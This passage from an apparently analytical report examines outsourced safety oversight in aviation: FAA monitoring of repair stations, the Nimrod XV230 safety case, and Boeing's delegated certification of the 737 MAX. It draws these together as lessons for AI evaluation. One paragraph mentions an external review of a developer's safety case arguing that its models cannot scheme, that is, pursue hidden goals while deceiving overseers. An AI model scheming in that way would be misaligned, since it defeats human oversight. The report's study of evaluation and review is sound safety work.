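As airlines sent more maintenance to outside repair stations, the FAA did not shift its inspections to match. At one airline that spent 44 percent of its maintenance budget on contractors, FAA inspectors made 400 inspections of in-house maintenance in fiscal year 2002 and seven of outside repair stations. FAA district offices were mainly responsible for repair stations but had to visit each one only once a year. One district inspector was responsible for 21 repair stations and 39 other certificate holders, including 21 agricultural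 operators. The inspectors assigned to airlines also visited repair stations, but they did not have to record which ones, so inspectors in the district offices could not look up their findings. The NTSB had described much the same gap in oversight after the ValuJet crash.

When the auditors visited 21 repair stations themselves, they found problems at 18, including wrong parts, out-of-date manuals and badly calibrated tools. They found these problems partly because they followed selected repairs from the arrival of a part until its return to the customer, whereas FAA inspectors usually had time to look at only one stage.

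The FAA also let some foreign regulators inspect foreign stations on its behalf. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that 14 of 16 files from these inspections were incomplete or incomprehensible. Some of the paperwork was in French, but the FAA had assigned its one French-speaking inspector to only three of the ten stations concerned. When the FAA re-inspected one station that a foreign regulator had already covered, it found 45 deficiencies. Officials at one foreign regulator said they saw no need to check the FAA's specific requirements. The FAA had thus delegated some of its inspections without verifying how well the foreign regulators did them, although it expected airlines to verify their contractors' work.

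### Firms the FAA had not counted

The FAA also allows firms with no repair station certificate to maintain airliners if an FAA-licensed mechanic oversees the work. The inspector general examined this arrangement in a December 2005 report. AviationPros' *Airlines' Repair Work Often Done Under Radar* described a crash whose details match the Charlotte accident. It reported that the contract mechanics who had worked on the aircraft shortly before the crash held FAA licences, but that their employer had no certificate.

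A certified firm must have suitable equipment, trained staff and an inspection system, and the FAA visits it. Uncertified firms did not have to meet these requirements, yet they could do any type or amount of work, and some replaced engines and doors. The FAA had not previously known that airlines used them for more than minor repairs. An individual mechanic's licence is a poor substitute for a firm's certificate, because most of the problems at Huntington, such as the shortage of inspectors and the false training records, concerned the organisation rather than one mechanic's qualifications.

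The FAA began asking airlines for voluntary quarterly reports on the repair stations that did their most critical and most frequent work. Calvin Scovell, the inspector general, told a House subcommittee that airlines left out some stations that repaired critical components, and that the FAA did not check the information it received, according to AVweb's *More FAA Oversight Of Repair Facilities Needed*. GAO found that only about 13 percent of airlines took part. The FAA dropped the reports in 2010.

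### Audits that relied on other audits

By 2008 the FAA depended heavily on airlines' audits of their contractors. It could approve a repair station for an airline's use based on the airline's first audit, even if FAA inspectors had found problems with how that airline did its audits. In one case, the FAA inspectors responsible for an airline did not visit a foreign engine workshop until five years after the agency had approved it. The workshop had repaired 39 of the 53 engines that the airline sent out.

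Airlines could also close an audit finding when the repair station promised in writing to fix the problem. Air Midwest's auditor had received such a letter from Raytheon Aerospace, whose answer about staff numbers was accurate but did not address the shortage of inspectors. To know whether the shortage had been fixed, someone had to visit the contractor or at least ask how many inspectors it had hired.

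At one heavy maintenance station, two airline audits and two FAA inspections missed serious weaknesses, including poor supervision of subcontractors. Another airline found them when it audited the station before signing a contract, and the station's managers stopped work for more than a month because of them. That audit may have been more thorough, but the airline also had no aircraft in the hangar yet and could take its business elsewhere. The DOT Office of Inspector General did not examine whether that made a difference.

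On-site inspections did not always produce useful evidence either. Representatives of two airlines made spot inspections at repair stations but wrote nothing down, so the airlines could not look for trends or check that faults had been fixed. An FAA inspector also failed to record in the agency's database a serious error that had affected 24 nose landing gears over two years.

Many airlines had written their manuals for their own hangars, and these did not explain how a contractor should do the same job. In 2008 the FAA was drafting a rule to deal with this but had put it off indefinitely. It issued its contract maintenance rule in 2015. The rule requires an airline to stay directly in charge of contracted work, provide the monthly list of contractors, and set out in its manual how contractors are to do the work. The list does not have to show how much work each contractor does. FAA officials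 told GAO that the rule met the inspector general's earlier request for mandatory reports on the volume of work, but GAO's 2016 report still called for the FAA to use such figures.

### More visits, though not always to the right place

In 2013 the inspector general audited the FAA's oversight of repair stations again and, according to HeliHub (2013), found the agency still more concerned with completing mandatory inspections than with moving its staff to the riskiest stations. The FAA has since introduced a system that scores risk and adjusts how often inspectors check each part of a station's operations, at intervals ranging from six months to two years.

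Inspector numbers alone are a poor guide to how closely the FAA watches a given repair station. In March 2016 the agency had 1,983 inspectors in its district offices, 859 assigned to airlines and 93 in the offices responsible for foreign stations. All of them had duties besides overseeing repair stations. The agency had completed at least 98 percent of its required repair station inspections in the preceding years. Some large stations received about 50 visits a year from the offices that oversee airlines, and a large station with certificates from many countries could have more than 400 inspections a year in all. FAA officials thought much of this was duplication. An inspector might visit a station with less prominent customers once or twice a year.

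Visits abroad were harder to arrange because inspectors often needed permission from the foreign government and the repair station, which generally ruled out surprise inspections. Staff at six of the 11 FAA offices that GAO interviewed valued surprise visits because they showed how a station worked on an ordinary day. Staff at three offices thought surprise made no difference, since a station could not disguise a complex process at short notice. The Huntington case only partly supports the majority view, because the FAA inspector rarely announced his visits and still did not find out who employed the mechanics.

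Remote inspection saves travel but makes it easier to miss problems outside the camera's view. Yamat reported on a 2026 audit that criticised some of the FAA's virtual inspections at United Airlines. That audit concerned the oversight of an airline's maintenance, so it is not evidence that contractors do worse work than airlines.

### Faults in the airlines' own hangars

Several of the problems auditors found at repair stations also existed in airlines' own maintenance. In 2001 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that special FAA teams had found fuel leaking under wings, and oil and hydraulic leaks, on several airlines' aircraft. The airlines' surveillance systems had missed poor work by both their own staff and contractors, and the FAA's regular inspectors had not caught this failure. In 2008 the office wrote that the issue was "not where maintenance is performed" but whether there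 was effective oversight.

Mechanics who don't work for contractors also skip steps. In a 2002 survey that the NTSB cited, 62 percent of aircraft mechanics said they had used methods they thought better than the written ones, and only 18 percent thought their manual described the best way to do a job. Contracting made this habit more dangerous at Huntington because the mechanics were new and did not expect to stay long, and the people who could have changed the procedure worked for another company several states away.

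### Did outsourcing make flying less safe?

Between 1996 and 2007, the major US airlines raised the share of their maintenance spending that went to contractors from 37 to 64 percent, and US airlines went on to achieve what GAO in 2016 called an "unprecedented safety record". This is good evidence that outsourcing did not make flying dramatically more dangerous. But improvements in cockpit warning systems, aircraft design and pilot training over the same years could have hidden a smaller effect.

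The audits do not measure such an effect. The auditors found problems at 18 of 21 repair stations, but they did not examine a comparable group of airline hangars, and many of the faults posed no immediate danger. GAO found that the FAA took enforcement action against foreign and domestic stations at similar rates. That comparison does not cover in-house work, and the rates depend partly on how often inspectors visit and what they can see.

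A better comparison would measure defects or incidents against the amount of work each type of workshop does, adjusting for the difficulty of the job and the age of the aircraft. Spending is a poor measure of the amount of work, because an engine overhaul costs far more per hour of labour than a cabin inspection. The FAA stopped collecting the more useful figures in 2010 and does not require airlines to supply them. Comparing American Airlines with other airlines during the period when it kept its heavy maintenance in-house would not settle the matter, because one airline differs from the others in too many ways.

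Fatal accidents are too rare and too hard to classify to show whether contracting out maintenance raises the accident rate. The fire on ValuJet 592 started in parts that a contractor had removed and packed, not in anything it had repaired. The crash of Air Midwest 5481 also required a loading error for which no maintenance contractor was responsible. A simple count would still attribute both accidents to outsourced maintenance, and with so few cases, reclassifying one or two could reverse the result. The accident investigations provide much stronger evidence about how supervision fails than about the effect of contracting out on the accident rate.

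## The Nimrod safety case, a safety assessment written and checked by contractors

In the early 2000s the UK's Ministry of Defence hired two companies to help it judge whether its Nimrod aircraft was safe. One wrote most of the assessment, and the other was supposed to give independent advice on it. Of the older cases, this is the closest to AI evaluation, because ValuJet and Air Midwest hired contractors to work on their aircraft rather than to assess safety.

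The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance plane derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006 one of them, serial number XV230, took on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan. About 90 seconds later the crew noticed the first signs of a fire, according to a ministerial statement in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007). The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. The aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board.

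The Defence Secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the crash. In its summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash.

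### A hot pipe beside a fuel tank

The fire started in a bay next to one of the fuel tanks, where a pipe called the cross-feed duct carried air from the engines at about 400°C. The manufacturer had fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace, the manufacturer's successor, added a branch for extra air conditioning in about 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. During refuelling, a tank further forward could overflow through a relief valve, and the fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep into the bay through joints and seals.

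Haddon-Cave thought an overflow was the most likely source of the fuel, and a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely. He had little physical evidence, because most of the wreckage had disappeared. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, responded to the Review by saying that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The doubt about the fuel matters less because fuel from either source needed something to ignite it, and Haddon-Cave had no doubt that this was the hot pipe.

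If the fuel did come from an overflow, it could have escaped without any part of the aircraft breaking. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, issued by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up after the Review, states that it is "at least as likely as not" that nothing failed. The RAF had maintained the aircraft correctly, so a mechanic would have had no fault to find. Someone had to question the design to find the hazard, and the safety case was the time to do it.

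### Two companies and a project team

Rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the group in the ministry that looked after the fleet's airworthiness and support, hired BAE Systems to do the first two phases of the safety case and did the third itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had once been part of the ministry, was the independent adviser. The ministry both operated the aircraft and regulated their airworthiness.

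The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing or checking its safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that very few staff at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, even knew the safety case existed.

### The history of hazard H73

The safety case listed the fire risk from the hot pipe as hazard H73. Assessing it properly meant finding out when the pipe was hot, how well insulation covered it, how often fuel leaked and what would put out a fire. The Military Aviation Authority describes errors on all four points.

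| Claim in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The pipe was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the pipe cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
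| The zone had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |

The safety case also missed the danger from the relief valve, although fuel had come out of it during earlier refuelling and got back into the fuselage. A few conversations at Kinloss would probably have corrected most of these errors. The false claim about fire suppression may have done the most damage, because it gave readers a reason to worry less about the rest of the entry.

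BAE Systems never finished assessing H73. When it handed over its work in 2004, 40 percent of the hazards were still "open", meaning BAE had not shown they were properly controlled, and 30 percent were "unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. Some hazards, including H73, were both.

At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the customer's project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task and that they could sign it off. The Review found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. For many of them, it had offered only a vague recommendation for "further work". Haddon-Cave later described the sign-off as taking place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

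This was deception, but it was fairly easy to detect, because the unresolved hazards were in BAE Systems' written reports and a careful reader could have counted them. Nobody on the project team read the reports carefully, and the team had left a relatively junior person to manage the project with little supervision.

The project team then had to rate the outstanding hazards itself. It rated H73 as "Tolerable", although a fire there could destroy the aircraft. In 2007, the RAF's own board of inquiry had already criticised the treatment of hazards as "overly optimistic", FlightGlobal reported. George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if the team had known what it had since learned, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. But the safety case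 was meant to provide that knowledge in advance, and much of it was available in the RAF's own records.

In November 2004, four months before the safety case was completed, the air-conditioning branch of the hot pipe ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". But the ministry did not study the history of these pipe failures or monitor the trend in fuel leaks, so nobody used either to reassess H73. Few people could have looked up the entry anyway. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the full safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

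### An adviser that had not read the reports

QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports. It had also sent an inadequately briefed representative to the most important handover meeting, where its staff asked no searching questions. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reported that QinetiQ's task manager, without reading the reports, had either signed them off himself or approved the sign-off.

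It was never clear what QinetiQ's approval was supposed to mean, though a signature from an independent company could still reassure anyone who did not ask what it had checked. Haddon-Cave, quoted in The Independent, thought QinetiQ should have acted as the ministry's independent "conscience", but the company never clarified its role. The project team also failed to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case properly. Nobody had therefore settled whether QinetiQ should check the engineering, check that BAE Systems had followed the right procedure, or just attend meetings and comment.

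QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems in that its client was the ministry. But the ministry supplied about 57 percent of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, according to an official report quoted by The Register (2007). That might have made QinetiQ's staff reluctant to hold up a project that their biggest customer wanted to finish. However, the figure is for the whole company, not this contract, and Haddon-Cave blamed an approach that was "fundamentally lax and compliant". Removing all of QinetiQ's financial ties to the ministry would not have helped if its staff had still not read the reports.

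Some AI developers have begun to publish safety cases, and outsiders have begun to review them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models are incapable of scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge of them. The reviewers found important gaps, and expect outside review to counter confirmation bias and conflicts of interest in developers' own safety cases. Outside review can do this only if the reviewers study the argument, as these did, and have the skill and time to challenge it. Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York, warned in 2008 that people often overlooked the skill needed to criticise a safety case, even though they recognised the skill needed to write one.

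### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

Haddon-Cave argued that the safety case rested on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If that was true, engineers only had to document what everybody already knew. They looked for evidence to support that conclusion and had little reason to look for evidence against it. They could then treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, even though it might be a sign that the aircraft was dangerous.

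The Nimrod's 30 years of service were weaker evidence of safety than they looked, though it was reasonable to give them some weight. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, so the Nimrod had flown without it for most of that time. The aircraft were also ageing, and the RAF was flying them harder because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan.

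The project team also failed to act as an "intelligent customer", an organisation with enough skilled staff of its own to specify, understand and judge the work it buys. In the Review's words, the team had "outsourced its thinking". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes a harsher passage, in which Haddon-Cave called the monitoring of BAE Systems the "antonym of intelligent". The team was still responsible for the safety case but either could not judge its quality or did not try to.

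The ministry's finances are part of the explanation. A defence review in 1998 began years of cuts and reorganisation, which Haddon-Cave described in the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The ministry's logistics organisation had a target of cutting its output costs by 20 percent in about five years. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 you had to be "on top of your budget" to get promoted, whereas earlier you had to be on top of airworthiness. The ministry also abolished posts and audits that had supported airworthiness, including the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF. Baber said he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of oversight above him.

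These pressures gave the project team more reason to finish the safety case than to find fault with the aircraft. Finishing it meant one less task for the team, while an open hazard would have required more engineering work and spending, and perhaps restrictions on an aircraft that the RAF needed and whose replacement was running late. BAE Systems also had reason to present its work as complete. Haddon-Cave found that the company had rushed the work and cut corners, although the project lasted almost four years.

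In July 1998 an RAF review team warned that the whole Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Notes of a meeting that September dismissed the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The people writing the safety case might also have learned from crews that the pipe stayed hot throughout a flight.

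The cuts explain the ministry's failures better than the contractors'. Baber's team was overstretched and had other priorities, which Haddon-Cave accepted as a partial explanation but not an excuse. The cuts do not explain why BAE Systems concealed the unresolved hazards or why QinetiQ approved reports that nobody there had read.

### The companies' apologies and the ten names

BAE Systems issued its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) the day after the report was published. The company acknowledged "a number of failings" in how it had applied its internal processes, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. That wording fits careless work better than deliberate concealment, which was the more serious finding.

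QinetiQ first said that it wanted time to digest the report. It then appointed Sir Robert Nelson, a former High Court judge, to examine the criticisms and its advisory work (QinetiQ, 2009). Nelson found that QinetiQ had already improved substantially since 2004. In April 2010, QinetiQ followed his recommendation to create the post of Group Safety Director (GovCon Wire, 2010). Bob Ainsworth, by then Defence Secretary, apologised to Parliament for the ministry's mistakes.

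Haddon-Cave also criticised ten people by name. Three worked at BAE Systems, three on the project team and two at QinetiQ. The other two were senior officers who had run defence logistics during the cuts. He wrote that he had named people only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest", according to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*.

Some critics of the Review thought it blamed the wrong people. The website *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that existing rules already required a continuous safety case, so Baber should have inherited one and had to commission it because his predecessors had not. It adds that by doing so he went further towards meeting his legal duties than they had. If this account of the earlier rules is right, the criticism is a good one, because an inquiry that names the people who commissioned a bad safety case, but not those who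 had none, could discourage managers from commissioning one.

But the Review blamed the ministry's organisation as well as individuals. Haddon-Cave devoted whole chapters to it, and he rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier" attitude to safety, because he thought the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure. Still, the ministry's organisation cannot account for every personal failure. A manager at QinetiQ could have declined to sign until someone had read the reports, whatever was happening to the defence budget. The criticism of the Review is most persuasive for the project team, whose leaders had too much to do and too little support.

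### Risk cases and a new regulator

The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). It set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying and created "duty holders", who are personally accountable for the risk to life in the flying they oversee. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government also promised to change the ministry's relationship with industry. The authority is separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft, but its powers come from the Defence Secretary, so it is less independent of the operator than the FAA is of an airline.

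Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to manage risk, not assume safety. He said the ministry should stop outsourcing them to industry and write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand, accessible and in proportion to the risk. He adopted a related idea from Kelly and John McDermid, also of the University of York, who thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where they are not, since no system is absolutely safe.

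Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints several years earlier. A railway inspector told it that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what happened in practice. ValuJet's auditors had done something similar at SabreTech when they noted a certificate missing from public display.

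The argument for writing safety cases in-house is weaker than Haddon-Cave made it sound. BAE Systems left hazard H73 open, but the ministry's own staff then rated it "Tolerable". They worked for the operator but still did not know how crews used the pipe, because they had not involved the people at Kinloss. Involving those people would probably have helped more than writing the safety case in-house. An in-house team may also be even more inclined than a contractor to believe that its aircraft is safe.

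The name "risk case" did not catch on. The Military Aviation Authority still uses "safety case" in its manual, and defines it as a valid and compelling case that a system "is safe" for a given use. The authority's audits later found that people in military aviation poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case. Too often it was a store of evidence with no argument linking that evidence to the claim that the system was safe. The teams responsible for buying and supporting equipment had often led the work, much as the Nimrod project team had. The authority commissioned a study of the problem, which reported in October 2016, and used its recommendations to revise the rules.

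## Boeing staff acting for the US aviation regulator

In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer's own employees do most of the official checking of a new design. The FAA delegates this work to a unit of the company's staff under a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). On the Nimrod, by contrast, the Ministry of Defence hired a second company to advise on BAE Systems' work. ODA unit members know the product far better than an outsider would, but they depend on the company for their pay and promotion.

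Boeing's unit did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general and a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities reached many of the same conclusions about delegation.

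### Who picks, pays and supervises the unit members

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, some company employees and some independent consultants, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 and finished introducing it in 2009. Boeing could then choose its own ODA unit members with little FAA involvement. By 2019 Boeing had about 1,500 unit members, all of whom it paid and supervised. Proposals for government-appointed AI auditors would avoid letting companies choose their own evaluators in this way.

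Boeing's managers and advisers also stood between the unit members and the FAA. A unit member could contact the agency directly to clarify a technical method, but not just to share a worry. This restriction spared the FAA's specialists a lot of enquiries. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the older representatives expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered, since the FAA rarely removed anyone, and one removal took more than three years.

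The FAA must review the unit's work and agree with it before issuing a type certificate, which approves a design, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*. The company also cannot issue its own original production certificate. For everything else, the FAA decides project by project which findings to make itself. It was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and handle anything new or critical to safety. But officials on airliner projects routinely delegate 90 percent of the work, according to Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees*.

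### A small function that grew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. In one test manoeuvre, the control column slackened when the rules required smooth resistance. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

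Boeing said little about MCAS in its early briefings to the FAA. It described MCAS as a modification of speed trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser, and said it would operate only in rare conditions. The FAA therefore gave MCAS little attention. In its original form, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's managers approved a redesign. MCAS could now operate at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. It could also do so repeatedly. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the Indonesian flight it activated more than 20 times.

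The FAA meanwhile delegated more of the work to Boeing. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. At first it kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's draft of one and delegated approval of that analysis to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other, which needed corrections, but let the unit approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft that March.

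### What the FAA's engineers did not know

Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some FAA offices knew more about it than others.

| FAA office | Role | What its staff knew of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Managed pilot training requirements | Nothing until after the first crash |
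| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversaw Boeing's unit | The staff who needed to know learned of it after the first crash |
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Took part in flight tests | They knew, because it affected their tests, but did not tell the other offices |

Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

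Boeing told the committee that it had never hidden MCAS, had called it "new" in communications with the FAA, and had told regulators many times about its wider operating range. That is partly right, since FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. But according to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned of "greater certification and training impact" if the company emphasised that MCAS was a new function. They agreed to use the name MCAS only within Boeing and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A unit member, who was supposed to represent the FAA, approved the plan.

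In December 2015 another unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a different member asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues explained the first concern away, and Boeing made minor adjustments after the second but found no "real requirement violation". Neither concern reached the FAA. Several unit members also knew that in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had found the result "catastrophic". They did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

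Boeing's insiders had therefore identified the main dangers more than two years before the first crash. This favours using insiders, since an outside firm might never have found those dangers. But ODA gave unit members no easy way to raise a concern with the regulator once their colleagues had dismissed it.

### How much of this was delegation's fault

The FAA's test pilots could have failed to tell their colleagues about the redesign under any system. The MAX was also a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so the FAA concentrated on individual changes rather than on how they worked together. The DOT inspector general's 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the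 first crash.

Delegation still probably mattered a lot. The panel of US and foreign authorities thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, a document setting out how to deal with a difficult feature. The FAA wrote 88 of these for the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The panel believed such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but Boeing's own staff had already raised similar questions. If the FAA had kept the safety analyses instead of delegating them, its engineers would have had another reason to study the system closely.

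The inspector general also found that Boeing's process did not make unit members independent enough. In some cases the same engineer had worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to a passage of the report quoted by World of Aviation. The inspector at Huntington who approved a job after helping to decide which steps to skip had much the same conflict. The FAA did not know how common such conflicts were. It announced in its *AVS Organization Designation Authorization ODA Office ODA Survey* (2021) that it would try to find out, and admitted that it had needed several attempts to confirm contact details for the people running these units.

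### Pressure on the checkers

In November 2016, while the MAX was being certified, Boeing surveyed its unit members. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. More than 520 people responded, and 39 percent of them, or roughly 200, perceived undue pressure. Of those, 80 percent had perceived it more than once. Among all respondents, 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, deadlines and confusion over their two roles.

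Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure. But people who know how to report it may still be afraid to.

Only about a third of the unit's members took part in the survey if Boeing had about 1,500 of them in 2016, as it did three years later, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The committee says in one place that the 39 percent perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim than its statement elsewhere that they believed they had experienced it. The survey did not measure whether anybody approved something unsafe because of pressure. There is also no matching survey of inspectors at outside firms, so these results cannot show that insiders feel more pressure than contractors do. Still, Boeing had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and 39 percent is alarming for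 people acting on the regulator's behalf.

Putting every checker on the government's payroll would not remove the pressure, because government staff felt it too. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety organisation in 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, though only a quarter of the organisation's 7,147 staff replied. One respondent wrote that meetings with Boeing felt like going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The House committee also found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. An investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee, which then had a Republican chairman, found that even after the crashes Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots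 reacted to an MCAS failure.

### The case for delegation

The FAA could not do all this work itself. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees in 2019, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's unit had 1,500 members. Aircraft have also become so complex that the people who understand a system best usually work for the company that designed it. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason.

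Defenders of the system could also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death in about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. This record is better evidence for delegation in general than for ODA. Most airliners in service then were types the FAA had approved before ODA was fully in place, when the agency still appointed individual representatives itself. The 787 and the MAX both went through ODA, and the FAA grounded both, though not every problem with them came from delegation. The record also covers only US airlines, so it excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

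The FAA's lack of expertise is a good reason to delegate, but delegating can reduce its expertise further. Engineers learn to judge a flight control system partly by working through the details of real ones, and the FAA's engineers were doing less of that. The foreign and US authorities found that the FAA's Boeing office had two technical staff for each aircraft programme, some of them new and with limited experience. They also found that its engineers may have lacked the insight to assess the MAX because they had been too little involved. A member of the Boeing unit wrote in 2016 of having "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting". The Nimrod project team, as a customer, had the same weakness.

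Shortages of staff and guidance also affected what the FAA noticed. In 2015 the inspector general reported that the FAA's oversight of ODA units often found paperwork errors rather than serious safety problems. In 2017 the unions representing FAA staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent, and that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe designs. Unions have an interest in keeping their members' jobs, but the MAX case supports their warning, because the FAA did not properly understand MCAS until the aircraft was already carrying passengers.

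### New rules and restored powers

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020, requires the FAA to approve everyone a company proposes for the unit that acts on the agency's behalf. It also allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on unit members. Boeing had already faced allegations of such pressure in two cases, which it settled for $1.21 million (Fierce Electronics, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*), a small sum for the company.

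The law also created a panel of experts, which met from March 2023 and finished its review in February 2024. The panel held more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations, published in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the company could still punish unit members through their salaries or through the ranking it uses to choose whom to furlough. FAA approval of appointments does not solve this, because Boeing controls what happens to unit members after they are appointed.

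The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the DOT inspector general's 2021 report, but the inspector general still lists two as open. One is to update the rule for changed versions of existing aircraft so that it deals with new technology. The other is to set formal procedures for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that let Boeing take MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing has meanwhile regained a separate power, to certify each finished jet as fit to fly before delivery. The FAA took over this work for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA alternated weekly. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing certify all aircraft of both types, because its findings and the FAA's had been similar (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA said its inspectors could now spend more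 time looking for defects earlier in production.

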